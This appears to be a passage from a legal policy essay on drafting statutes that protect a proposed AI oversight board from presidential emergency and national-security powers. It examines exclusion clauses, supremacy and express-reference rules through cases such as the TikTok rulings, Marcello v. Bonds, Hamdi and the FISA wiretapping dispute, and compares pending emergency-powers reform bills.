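The government had argued that the exclusion applied only if the purpose of an order was to control information. Beetlestone looked at the order's effects instead, because courts had excused sanctions based on their purpose before 1988, and Congress had added "indirectly" to stop them. She accepted that an effect could be too remote to count, as in an earlier case where a businessman complained that a ban on travel to Cuba kept him from importing Cuban posters, and an appeals court let the ban stand. She didn't think this was a problem in TikTok's case, since the ban would cut off more than 100 million people.

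In his December opinion, Nichols reasoned that an official regulates something indirectly only if controlling it is one of the official's goals. Any other effect is an incidental burden, which the law allows. For example, the government might be able to close the New York Times if the paper were smuggling drugs along with its newspapers, but it could not use IEEPA to close the paper in order to stop the news, even by forbidding companies to sell it ink. TikTok won on this test because the government had stated two goals in its own documents, keeping users' data from China and stopping Chinese propaganda, and both concerned what people sent over the app.

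The Pentagon might issue a priority order for a model whose training run the board has refused, without mentioning the board. On Beetlestone's reading, an exclusion clause covering indirect action would block the order, because obeying the order would defeat the refusal. On Nichols's reading, the government could answer that its goal was a better military model and that the harm to the board's decision was incidental. A careful official would keep any complaint about the board out of the file, unlike the Commerce Department in 2020, which included its complaints about propaganda.

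The statute should therefore expressly forbid any use of a listed power that defeats a board decision, whatever its stated purpose. That wording could also cover measures that nobody would sensibly call an override. For example, if a failing grid forced the president to ration electricity, the order might delay a run that the board had approved. The clause would need an exception for general measures that do not single out AI developers or the board.

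### What Congress did about TikTok

No appeals court decided whether the 2020 rulings were right. President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021, and the government dropped its appeals.

Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed on April 24, 2024. The act named TikTok and ByteDance and gave them 270 days to arrange a sale. Without a sale by then, app stores could no longer distribute the app and American companies could no longer host it. The courts had blocked much the same prohibitions in 2020. Because the act did not rely on IEEPA, it left IEEPA's exclusion unchanged.

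TikTok was left with the argument that the act violated freedom of speech. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. President Trump, back in office, told the Justice Department not to enforce the act and kept extending the delay until ByteDance moved the American business into a new joint venture in January 2026.

Calling this history a defeat for the exclusion seems too harsh, even though Congress eventually authorized what the exclusion had prevented. The exclusion limits what a president can do under IEEPA, and it was never meant to limit Congress. It kept the app running through the end of Trump's first term, though it doesn't account for the whole delay, because Biden chose to drop the original ban. The eventual ban passed both houses with large majorities. For a board, the comparable result would be that a president who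 wanted to reverse a refusal had to ask Congress for a new law, which supporters of exclusion clauses would consider a success.

### British and German exclusions

Other countries have used exclusions to protect particular laws and institutions. Part 2 of the United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament, including regulations that "disapply or modify" existing laws. Under section 23, however, the regulations may not impose military service, ban strikes, or amend the Human Rights Act 1998 or Part 2 itself. Protecting Part 2 stops ministers from using an emergency to rewrite the limits on their own powers. An American drafter should likewise bar the president from altering the exclusion clause.

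The British government chose to keep its list short. A parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill in 2003 recommended protecting many more constitutional laws, including Magna Carta and the Bill of Rights. A minister could now point out that Parliament considered those laws and left them off.

Section 23 also leaves a gap, because ministers have the power to "disapply or modify" laws but the section forbids them only to "amend" the protected ones. A minister might therefore claim to suspend the Human Rights Act without amending it. Another section closes much of this gap by letting courts strike down emergency regulations that breach the rights in that act. The American version would be safer if it listed every verb: alter, suspend, delay, disregard and defeat.

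Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects an institution, the Federal Constitutional Court, from emergency powers. Parliament can declare a state of defence if Germany is under armed attack or about to be. If parliament cannot meet, a 48-member Joint Committee can legislate in its place. Article 115g forbids anyone to impair the position or work of the court or its judges. The committee may change the law governing the court only if the court agrees that the change is needed to keep it working.

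A clause modeled on Article 115g would be wider than a list of powers. It would protect the board's members, staff, funds and access as well as its decisions, so it would also cover attempts to disable the board without changing any decision. However, Article 115g is part of the German constitution, which takes a two-thirds vote in both houses to amend and which the Joint Committee cannot amend at all. An American statute would have no such protection, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

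Neither text has had a real test. Germany has never declared a state of defence. In March 2020 British ministers imposed the first COVID-19 lockdown under a 1984 public health law instead of Part 2, so the limits in section 23 did not apply.

### How an exclusion clause can fail

The most obvious weakness of a list is that officials can turn to a power it omits, as the British lockdown illustrates. Courts often assume that when a legislature lists some things, it meant to leave out the rest. If the board's statute named IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and the Export Control Reform Act, a government lawyer could argue that Congress knew about section 706 of the Communications Act and chose to leave it available. The clause would then leave the board slightly worse off under section 706 than if Congress had written nothing.

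Even a well-tested exclusion limits only the powers granted by its own statute. IEEPA's exclusion therefore offered little help against the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which rested on export-control law. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a company that sued over the order argued that the models were informational materials. A judge could agree and still find that the exclusion did not apply. The essay notes that the export rules have their own exception for widely distributed software, but it is in the Commerce Department's regulations, which the department can rewrite.

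A general formula such as "No emergency or national-security authority may be used against the Board" omits nothing, but it leaves a judge to decide whether it covers powers such as revoking a foreign researcher's visa or classifying a document. The ABC case shows what can happen when an agency wants to read general words narrowly. The decision's reasoning would carry less weight now, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A judge could still share Sprizzo's worry about the president's role in foreign affairs, and that worry grows as the formula gets broader.

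Lists also go out of date. Congress may later create a new power, as it did in the 2024 act on TikTok, and a list of old powers will not include it. References to other laws can also become obsolete. IEEPA's exclusion has an exception for certain export-controlled goods, which it identifies by citing two sections of an older export law. Congress repealed both sections in 2018 and never updated the citation.

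### Combining a list with a general formula

Drafters usually deal with these problems by combining general words with a list of examples. The 1994 version of IEEPA's exclusion protects "any information or informational materials", followed by examples introduced by "including but not limited to". The examples settle the easy cases, and the general words cover things nobody thought to list. Nichols used both in September 2020, when he compared TikTok to a news wire feed, which is on the list, and relied on the phrase about any medium of transmission.

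The clause would protect the board from a range of powers, so it would list those powers. It could forbid the use against the board of "any authority to act in an emergency or for national defense or security, including but not limited to" IEEPA, the Defense Production Act, the Export Control Reform Act, section 706 and the Pentagon's supply-chain powers.

An exclusion that covers similar powers as well as listed ones loses some of the plainness that made it attractive. A judge can easily apply it to a listed power but has to decide whether any other power is similar enough, and courts often read general words in light of the examples beside them. If every example is a power over commerce, a judge may conclude that the exclusion covers only such powers, which would leave out the president's power to build a data center on a military base. The examples should therefore be as varied as the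 powers the exclusion is meant to cover.

A broad clause also needs exceptions, because nobody wants it to stop the government from arresting a spy at an AI laboratory. The government can then argue that its action falls within one of them. IEEPA's exclusion does not protect acts that the espionage laws prohibit, and in 2020 the government tried to fit TikTok into that exception. Judge Nichols found it implausible that users' films, photos and personal information were defense secrets. The government's argument would be far more plausible for the weights of an advanced AI model.

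Some of the loss is avoidable. Congress can put the list and the formula in separate sentences, so that a judge who narrows one has less reason to narrow the other, and can add a sentence saying that leaving a power off the list implies nothing about it. Congress could also copy the location of IEEPA's exclusion, which is its most useful feature. The exclusion is in the same section as the power it limits, so a president who invokes the power has to accept the limit. If the board's exclusion appeared only in the board's own statute, a president could claim that the statute granting the power prevailed. To prevent this, Congress could also write the exclusion into each of those other statutes. In the House, the Defense Production Act belongs to the Financial Services Committee, IEEPA and export controls to Foreign Affairs, and the Communications Act to Energy and Commerce, so the board's supporters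 would have to win over at least three committees.

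## The view that the law should declare itself supreme over other statutes

An exclusion clause in the board's statute leaves a gap if another act lets the president do what the board has forbidden, because a court still has to decide which act prevails. Congress can settle this in advance by giving the board's statute priority over other laws. The statute doesn't have to list those laws, so drafters don't have to guess which power a future president will use.

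Congress usually does this with one of three devices. For the board they might read:

- **Notwithstanding clause:** "Notwithstanding any other provision of law, no person may begin a covered training run without the Board's approval."
- **Exclusive-means clause:** "The procedures of this Act are the exclusive means by which any official may authorize a covered training run."
- **Express-reference rule:** "No other law supersedes this Act unless it refers to this Act and states that it does so."

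### What a notwithstanding clause settles

Judges usually read "notwithstanding" literally. In *Cisneros v. Alpine Ridge Group* (1993), a dispute over rents in subsidized housing, the Supreme Court held that a notwithstanding clause "clearly signals" an intention to override conflicting provisions. But the Ninth Circuit has held several times that "notwithstanding any other law" does not always mean every other law.

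The Supreme Court was cautious too in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022). Three Muslim men in California sued the FBI, alleging that it sent an informant to spy on them because of their religion. The government wanted to withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege, which protects information whose disclosure could endanger national security. The men relied on a section of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that requires judges to review certain surveillance evidence in private "notwithstanding any other law". The Court unanimously held that the section did not displace the privilege, partly because the act does not mention it. A drafter who wants to displace a particular power should therefore name it after the general words, although this brings back part of the list that the approach was meant to avoid.

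A notwithstanding clause also has no effect unless the two laws conflict. If a board had approved Claude Fable 5 before the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, Anthropic could have complied with both the board's decision and the letter by keeping the model offline, because an approval permits a release without requiring one. To create a conflict, Congress would have to give developers a right to release whatever the board approves, which many supporters of a board would not want to do.

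### Exclusive procedures and *Marcello v. Bonds*

An exclusive-means clause can apply even where two laws could both operate, because it rules out every other legal means of doing the same thing. The Supreme Court gave strong effect to such a clause in *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955).

The government ordered Carlos Marcello deported over a 1938 marijuana conviction. He objected that the officer who heard his case worked under officials who investigated and prosecuted such cases. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 forbade that arrangement, and its express-reference rule let later laws modify the act only "expressly". The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 allowed the arrangement and made its own hearings the "sole and exclusive procedure" for deciding whether to deport someone, but it did not mention the 1946 act.

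Justice Tom Clark, writing for the majority, compared the two procedures point by point and concluded that Congress had used the 1946 act as a model and deliberately departed from it. The same two legislators had sponsored both laws. Early versions of the immigration bill had included a notwithstanding clause that named the 1946 act, but Congress dropped it without explanation. Clark thought the drafters might have found it unnecessary. He accepted that courts should not lightly presume an exemption, but the Court refused to make Congress use "magical passwords" to create one. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, noted that Congress had expressly exempted deportation hearings in a 1950 spending law, and he found nothing similar in the 1952 act.

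*Marcello* should help a board against older laws. The board's statute would be newer than the Defense Production Act (DPA), and a detailed approval procedure that Congress had made exclusive would have a good chance of prevailing over the DPA's general power to place orders. But the case weakens the board's position against newer laws, because it means a later Congress can displace an express-reference rule without mentioning the rule.

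### Why a statute that changes the NEA must name it

The express-reference rule of the National Emergencies Act (NEA), 50 U.S.C. § 1621(b), allows a later law to supersede the provisions on declaring and ending emergencies only if it does so "in specific terms, referring to this subchapter", and declares that it is superseding them.

Suppose Congress writes, "Notwithstanding any other provision of law, an emergency order against the board expires after 30 days." A government lawyer could argue that this clause can't shorten the NEA's renewable one-year period because it doesn't refer to the NEA. The board's lawyer would answer that a shorter limit adds to the NEA without superseding it, or that *Marcello* makes the missing reference harmless. The board might well win, but the order could stay in force while they argued.

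Adding this sentence would avoid the dispute: "This section supersedes sections 201 and 202 of the National Emergencies Act to the extent that they would allow a longer period." Without the words "to the extent", a broader reference might remove the Act's other limits along with the one-year period.

The NEA's express-reference rule covers only title II, which, as the Office of Legal Counsel explained in its 2016 opinion, consists of the provisions on declaring and ending emergencies. The president's duty to name the powers being used is in title III, and the duty to report orders and spending is in title IV. A later law could therefore weaken those duties without naming the NEA, which is a good reason to repeat them in the board's statute.

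Congress often follows such rules. It passed IEEPA, the sanctions law, a year after the NEA. Section 207 of IEEPA, which Counsel Stack reproduces, names the NEA where it lets a president keep some foreign property blocked after an emergency ends. In 1983 Congress provided that another law could reduce the protection of Social Security benefits from creditors only by expressly referring to the section that protects them. When Congress decided in 1996 to let the government collect old debts from those benefits, it named that section. The Supreme Court relied on that reference in *Lockhart v. United States* (2005), which allowed the government to withhold part of a man's benefits to recover his student loans. In these cases the rule seems to have worked as a reminder to the drafters of the later law.

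### When Congress gives two laws priority

"Notwithstanding any other provision of law" is a common phrase in federal statutes, so the board's clause may well conflict with the same clause in another statute. Suppose a later act provides that "notwithstanding any other provision of law, the Secretary of Defense may acquire any AI system needed for national defense". Neither clause can settle the conflict, because each directs the judge to disregard the other law.

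Judges then apply their ordinary rules, first trying to read the two laws so that both can operate. If that fails, they tend to favor a specific law over a general one and a later law over an earlier one. Those two rules can conflict, as they did in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). A 1934 law gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 law banned racial discrimination in federal employment. The Supreme Court held that the hiring preference survived because it dealt with a specific situation and Congress had shown no clear intention to repeal it.

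A judge might reconcile the two AI laws by holding that the secretary may acquire only systems that a company can lawfully build. The board's refusal would then stand. If the judge could not reconcile them, each side would argue that its own law was more specific, since the first is about training AI and the second about military purchases. The judge might then settle the conflict by applying the law that was passed later.

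Congress keeps renewing the DPA, so if it extended the DPA after creating the board, the government could argue that the DPA had become the later law. That argument is fairly weak, since an extension normally continues an old power without enlarging it. Congress could still rule it out by applying the board's express-reference rule to laws "enacted or extended before, on or after" the date of the board's statute.

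### One Congress cannot bind the next

The Supreme Court wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". An express-reference rule looks like an attempt to do that, because it requires future Congresses to use particular words. Courts have avoided this problem by treating these rules as guides to what a later Congress meant. The clearest modern example is *Dorsey v. United States* (2012).

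Under a 1986 law, anyone convicted of trafficking five grams of crack cocaine faced at least five years in prison. The Fair Sentencing Act, which took effect on August 3, 2010, reduced the penalties for crack. It did not specify which penalties applied to people who committed their crimes before that date but were sentenced afterwards. The old penalties seemed to apply, because an 1871 statute preserves them unless the new law "shall so expressly provide".

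The U.S. Supreme Court applied the lower penalties anyway, by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that Congress could repeal the 1871 statute or exempt a new law from it, even by implication. He treated the statute as "an important background principle of interpretation". Judges could apply new penalties to old crimes only if they were satisfied that the usual evidence of Congress's intention clearly supported doing so.

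Breyer found that it did, largely because the sentences would otherwise have been bizarre. A first offender with four grams would have received about two years under the new sentencing guidelines, while an otherwise identical offender with five grams would still have received at least five years under the old law. The four dissenters thought the evidence was insufficient.

An express-reference rule therefore requires a judge to have better evidence before concluding that a later law displaced an earlier one. If Congress later passed a vague law about American leadership in AI, the rule should protect the board. But if a later law could not work without displacing the board, a judge would probably find that it had done so, even if nobody in Congress had mentioned the board. The split in *Dorsey* suggests that cases in between would be hard to predict.

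This principle protects later Congresses. A president can rely on it only if a later Congress has passed a law that displaces the earlier one. The risk is that government lawyers will interpret a later law as displacing the earlier one when few members of Congress thought it would.

### The Non-Detention Act and *Hamdi*

Congress passed the Non-Detention Act in 1971, when it repealed a 1950 law that had allowed the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency. Members were very mindful of the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The act forbade the government to detain any citizen "except pursuant to an Act of Congress".

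Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The resolution did not mention detention. That autumn, American allies in Afghanistan captured Yaser Hamdi, a US citizen, and the US military later held him in the United States without charge.

In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), five justices concluded that the resolution satisfied the 1971 act. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of them, reasoned that capturing and holding enemy fighters is a basic part of war, so Congress had authorized it by authorizing force. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed on that point. Justice David Souter, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, disagreed. Congress had carefully limited the detention of foreign terrorism suspects in the USA PATRIOT Act a few weeks after the attacks, and he doubted that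 the same Congress had meant to let citizens be detained without a clear justification.

The ruling was fairly narrow. It concerned a man whom the government accused of fighting alongside the enemy on a foreign battlefield, and the Court also required the government to let him contest that accusation before a neutral decision-maker. But the 1971 act required only "an Act of Congress", a condition satisfied by any act, including one whose drafters had not been thinking about the detention of citizens.

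### How the surveillance act's exclusivity clause failed

The government also used the 2001 authorization of force to get around a much more detailed law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress had passed FISA in 1978, after Senate investigators exposed decades of spying on Americans. The act set up a special court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the United States. An exclusivity clause made FISA and the criminal code's wiretap rules "the exclusive means" for such surveillance. Another section made it a crime for officials to conduct surveillance "except as authorized by statute".

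Shortly after the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency (NSA) tap communications between people in the United States and people abroad, without an order from the FISA court, when one party appeared to have links to al Qaeda. The *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. The following month, the Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006) set out the government's defense:

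1. FISA's criminal ban exempted surveillance "authorized by statute", which meant any statute, whether or not it amended FISA.
2. The 2001 authorization of force was a statute.
3. *Hamdi* showed that the authorization covered the usual incidents of war without naming them, and armies have long intercepted enemy communications.
4. The exclusivity clause reflected the laws that existed in 1978. Congress could not have meant to stop a later Congress from authorizing surveillance in some other way, and might not have had the power to do so.
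5. If any doubt remained, courts should read the laws so as to avoid a clash with the president's constitutional powers, which the department thought would justify the program in any case.

A group of law professors had a good answer to the comparison with *Hamdi*, pointing out that FISA tried to create an exclusive procedure, whereas the Non-Detention Act does not. The department replied that Congress had regulated detention in great detail too, through the criminal code and other laws.

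Congress had also amended FISA several times in the months after it authorized force. In December 2001, for example, it extended the time limit on emergency surveillance approved by the attorney general from 24 to 72 hours. It is hard to see why Congress would have made such changes if it had already authorized the president to bypass FISA in the conflict with al Qaeda. The department answered that these amendments improved FISA for general use and did not affect wartime powers.

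FISA has a wartime clause, 50 U.S.C. § 1811, which lets the president conduct surveillance without a court order for up to fifteen days after Congress declares war, "notwithstanding any other law". Critics could say that Congress had considered war in 1978 and settled on fifteen days. The Justice Department argued that the clause covered only formal declarations of war, the last of which came in the Second World War. In its view, the fifteen days gave Congress time to pass something broader, and the 2001 authorization was broader.

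The department also thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to search the whole US Code three days after an attack. Critics replied that the administration had since had four years to ask for an amendment. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales had said that members of Congress advised him that getting one would be "difficult, if not impossible". He later explained that it would have been difficult to pass an amendment without compromising the program.

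The department's reading of "authorized by statute" was plausible on its own, but its reading of the exclusivity clause was much weaker because it left the clause with almost no effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*, published the same month, concluded that a court was unlikely to accept that Congress had authorized the program. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* in June 2006, when it held that the 2001 authorization did not expand the president's power to set up military commissions.

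The courts never settled whether the surveillance itself was legal. A federal judge in Detroit held the program unlawful in August 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case the next year because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. The administration had already moved the program under the FISA court's supervision in January 2007, after running it for more than five years without that court's orders.

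### The 2008 wording and what has tested it

Congress rewrote the clause in the U.S. Congress' *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008). The changes mainly answered the department's first and fourth arguments.

| | Before 2008 | Since 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Exception to the criminal ban | Surveillance "authorized by statute" | Surveillance authorized by FISA, by three named chapters of the criminal code, or by an "express statutory authorization" that meets the exclusivity clause |
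| How another law can authorize surveillance | The exclusivity clause did not address this | "Only an express statutory authorization for electronic surveillance" can add another exclusive means |

The 2001 authorization would fail the new test because it never mentions surveillance. A later law would pass if it expressly authorized surveillance, even without mentioning FISA. In that respect the clause is less strict than the NEA's rule. This may make it more durable, since a judge can enforce it by asking what the later Congress authorized, without faulting that Congress for leaving out a reference to FISA.

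Congress also changed the certificate the government gives telephone and internet companies when it asks for help without a court order. If the attorney general relies on a statute, the certificate must now identify the specific provision. Under a similar rule for an AI board, an official who ordered a company to start a training run that the board had refused would have to state the legal basis in writing. The company's lawyers could then check whether the cited provision had anything to do with AI training.

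However, in the same act Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to the companies that had helped with the original program. An AI company that expected similar treatment would have less reason to resist an unlawful order. FISA does let people sue the individuals who spied on them illegally, and in 2024 Congress raised the minimum damages for Americans to $10,000 or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. But a federal appeals court held in 2012 that this section does not allow suits against the government.

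No court appears to have decided whether the 2008 wording would stop a president who relied on a general authorization. The closest thing to a test has come from section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Congress let it lapse on June 12, 2026. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the law allows collection to continue until the FISA court's yearly approval runs out.

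The court last gave that approval in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. It is mildly encouraging that they asked for authority rather than claiming they already had it, but they have not yet had to choose between stopping the collection and finding another legal basis for it. They may face that choice around March 2027 if Congress has not acted. The exclusivity clause might not cover all the collection, because FISA defines "electronic surveillance" fairly narrowly.

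### Closing the exception for other law

Defenders of supremacy clauses can reply that FISA failed because of an exception Congress wrote into it. The criminal ban allowed surveillance "authorized by statute", and the government argued that another statute authorized its program. Without that exception, the government would have had to rely much more heavily on the president's constitutional powers. No statute can rule out that argument, which the department presented as a fallback. Defenders can also point out that Congress fixed the wording within three years of learning about the program.

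This seems right as far as the wording goes, and it matters because drafters write such exceptions almost by habit. A bill might forbid training runs "except as authorized by the Board or otherwise by law", perhaps so that Congress could approve a run directly. A DPA order is also authorized by law, so the Pentagon could use the exception to get around a refusal. A safer exception would cover only "an Act of Congress enacted after this Act that refers to this section and authorizes the training run". A resolution allowing "all necessary measures" in response to a cyberattack three days earlier would not qualify.

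Congress has tried wording this strict before. Under section 8 of the War Powers Resolution of 1973, no law, including a spending law, counts as authorizing the president to send troops into combat unless it specifically authorizes that action and states that it is intended as authorization under the resolution. The Department of Justice cited section 8 in 2006 as an example of the "far clearer" language that FISA lacked.

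But the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which prepared the 2006 paper, had already found a way around section 8. In 1999, President Clinton continued bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo past the resolution's 60-day limit. The office concluded in 2000 that Congress had authorized him to continue by funding the campaign, although the spending law did not refer to the resolution. It reasoned that one Congress could not dictate how a later one expresses its approval.

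Congress had at least voted money for that campaign, which is much better evidence of approval than the 2001 resolution was for wiretapping. The equivalent for an AI board would be a spending law that funded a specific training run after the board had refused it. Some defenders might accept that as a decision by Congress. Others would want the statute to say that funding a project does not authorize it, but section 8 already contained such a rule when the office gave its advice.

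## The view that Congress should have to approve any override

The disputes over wiretapping and Kosovo were about whether Congress had already agreed to what the president was doing. Many reformers of emergency law would avoid such disputes by requiring a vote in Congress. They accept that a president may need extra power immediately in a crisis, but think he or she should keep it beyond the first few weeks only if Congress approves. Their bills deal with national emergencies in general, so the drafter of an AI statute could borrow the idea but would have to adapt most of the details.

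### The reformers' case

Goitein compares emergency powers to the instructions a patient leaves for doctors in advance. Congress guesses what powers a president might need in a crisis that moves too fast for Congress to act. A president who relies on that guess after Congress has voted the other way is like a doctor who follows the old instructions while the patient is awake and asking for something else. Goitein also objects that the person who declares an emergency gains power from it. She thinks Congress could act quickly enough, and points out that it passed the 342-page USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

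*Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Thallam, 2024) is testimony from the same hearing. Thallam had worked on an earlier reform bill as a Senate aide and had since joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group. He argues that a real emergency should be obvious enough for elected representatives to recognize, and that their approval not only limits presidents but also gives emergency measures political legitimacy. Similarly, if Congress approved an override of an AI board, the company and the board would have much less reason to fight it in court.

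The idea has unusually broad support. Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* (2023) lists the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, FreedomWorks and the R Street Institute among its backers, and notes that senators ranging from Bernie Sanders to Ted Cruz supported earlier bills. To explain their support, Democrats tend to cite President Trump's border wall, and Republicans President Biden's attempt to cancel student debt under the COVID-19 emergency.

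The groups differ on details. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, recommends a vote after 30 days and another each year. It also recommends barring presidents from using an emergency to pay for things Congress has refused to fund. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, wants a vote after 30 days and then every six months (Kimbrell and Schmidt, 2024, *AFP Foundation letter to Senate committee*).

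### How the default would change

At present an emergency can continue year after year unless Congress or the president stops it. Both houses have treated the NEA's six-monthly vote as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. The reform bills reverse the default, a change Protect Democracy calls a "simple flip", so that an emergency ends if Congress does nothing.

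Since *INS v. Chadha*, 34 senators have been able to keep an emergency in force by sustaining the president's veto of a resolution to end it. Under the reform bills, the emergency would end unless Congress passed a resolution approving it, so the president could not use the veto to prolong it. If every member voted, 51 senators or 218 representatives could end the emergency by voting no.

Requiring Congress to approve an emergency goes further than restoring the original NEA, under which both houses had to agree to end one. Under the reform bills, either house could end an emergency by refusing to approve it. If a 30-day limit had applied in 2019, the border-wall emergency would have ended on March 17, because both houses opposed it. Instead it lasted until President Biden ended it in 2021. If such a law were in force in January 2027, when Democrats take over both houses, President Trump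 would need Democratic votes to keep any new emergency the law covered.

### The three bills

Representatives Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, sponsor the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They reintroduced it on August 20, 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (2026). A House committee approved the previous version in September 2024.

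Cohen had also introduced H.R. 3908, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), in June 2025, and it went to four committees. The third bill is H.R. 5220, the *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which Representative Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced that September. Its Title III is called the REPUBLIC Act. The bill went to seven committees, and in June 2026 PolicySoup's *Congressional Power of the Purse Act*, a bill-tracking page, still listed it as in committee. All three bills will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

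| | ARTICLE ONE Act | H.R. 3908 | REPUBLIC Act (in H.R. 5220) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit without approval | 30 calendar days | 20 days on which Congress is in session | 45 calendar days |
| After approval | One year, then a new vote each year | The same, but never more than five years in all | One year, then a new vote each year |
| Reports | With the declaration, then at least every six months | With the declaration, then at least every three months | With the declaration, then at least every six months |
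| Fast-track voting | Committees lose control after 10 days; 10 hours of Senate debate; members may add or remove powers that the president has listed | Senate committees lose control after 10 days and House committees after seven legislative days; 10 hours of Senate debate; no Senate amendments | Committees lose control after 10 days; 10 hours of Senate debate; no amendments |
| Repeat declarations | None for "the same circumstances" during that president's term | None for "substantially the same circumstances" during that term, or ever after the five-year limit | None for "the same circumstances" during that president's term |
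| Emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone | Exempt | Exempt, even with some other sanctions and immigration powers added | Exempt |
| Communications Act, section 706 | No change | No change | President must declare a national emergency first |

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the REPUBLIC Act in 2024. A Senate committee approved it by 13 votes to 1, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Reforming Emergency Powers to Uphold the Balances and Limitations Inherent in the Constitution* (2024). Josh Hawley, the sponsor of the AI testing bill, cast the only vote against it. In January 2025 Paul tried to attach the act to an immigration bill. The Congressional Record's *REPUBLIC Act* (2025) shows that the Senate ordered his amendment to lie on the table, where amendments wait until someone calls them up.

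How a bill counts days affects how long an emergency can last without Congress's approval. Under H.R. 3908 the clock stops whenever Congress is away, so a president who declared an emergency at the start of the August recess could keep it in force well into the autumn. A "legislative day" in the House also lasts until the House adjourns, so leaders friendly to the president could stretch one over several calendar days. Counting calendar days leaves less room for such tactics. The ARTICLE ONE Act does this but delays the start of its 30-day period if an attack or other emergency makes it physically impossible for Congress to meet.

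H.R. 3908 has two limits that the others lack. First, a president could use emergency powers only to address the emergency that he or she had declared. This would stop a president from reusing an old emergency for another purpose, as President Trump did in 2017 when he used the September 11 emergency to address a shortage of Air Force pilots. Second, a president could not use emergency powers to authorize or fund anything for which Congress has withheld authorization or funding since the emergency began. This limit would not cover refusals by an AI board, but an AI statute could give them the same effect.

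The bill also appears to contain a copying error. Its express-reference rule and its IEEPA exemption both depend on the date when Congress enacts the "Congressional Power of the Purse Act", which is a different bill. If Congress passed only H.R. 3908, neither provision would have a working date.

The REPUBLIC Act's short change to section 706 is useful because it would stop a president from citing a "threat of war" to avoid the NEA. Under H.R. 5220, the president would have to proclaim that "a national emergency exists by virtue of there being" such a threat. The emergency would then end after 45 days without a vote. Paul's 2024 bill would have repealed these powers entirely.

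### What the IEEPA exemption would leave open

The sponsors exempted emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone because most of them are ordinary sanctions programs. When the Senate committee wrote its 2024 report, 40 of the 43 emergencies in force were of this kind, and few members wanted to vote on each one every year. Thallam recalls that the committee's members argued only about the scope of the earlier bill, including whether it should cover IEEPA.

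Goitein thinks leaving IEEPA as it is would be a mistake. After the September 11 attacks, the government used the law against several Muslim American charities, some of which had to close although the government never proved its case in court. She would require Congress to approve sanctions too, but let it vote on many programs together.

The exemption would leave an AI board exposed to any order that a president could base on IEEPA alone, such as a ban on serving foreign customers whom the board had approved. The order could last as long as the president kept renewing the emergency. Under H.R. 3908, the president could also suspend the entry of foreign researchers without losing the exemption, because the bill lets a president combine IEEPA with that immigration power.

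In all three bills, a president who adds an unrelated emergency power to an IEEPA emergency loses the exemption. This prevents the president from using a sanctions program as cover for, say, military construction. But a president could probably avoid the rule by declaring two emergencies, one for the sanctions and one for everything else, because only the second would need a vote.

A larger gap than the exemption is that the bills apply only to powers that depend on a declared emergency. They would not have required a vote on the Pentagon's February 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act or the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. Even if the bills had covered export controls, none of the three time limits would have run out before the department partly reversed its restrictions, after about two and a half weeks.

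### Adapting approval to an AI board

An AI statute could close the gap by requiring Congress to approve any action that overrides the board, whatever power the president uses. It might provide: "No action that alters, suspends or defeats a decision of the Board may remain in effect for more than ten days unless Congress approves it by joint resolution." This would cover priority orders and export letters as well as actions under a declared emergency.

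An official could still deny that an order defeats any board decision. The statute could therefore let the board start the ten days by certifying that the order conflicts with a decision, and let the government challenge the certificate in court.

A shorter limit also requires faster voting. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a House committee can hold a resolution for ten days, and members must then wait until the third legislative day to bring it up. An override with a ten-day limit would expire before an uncooperative committee had to release the resolution. The statute would have to cut the committee stage to two or three days. Otherwise, the president could fairly complain that Congress never had a chance to approve the override.

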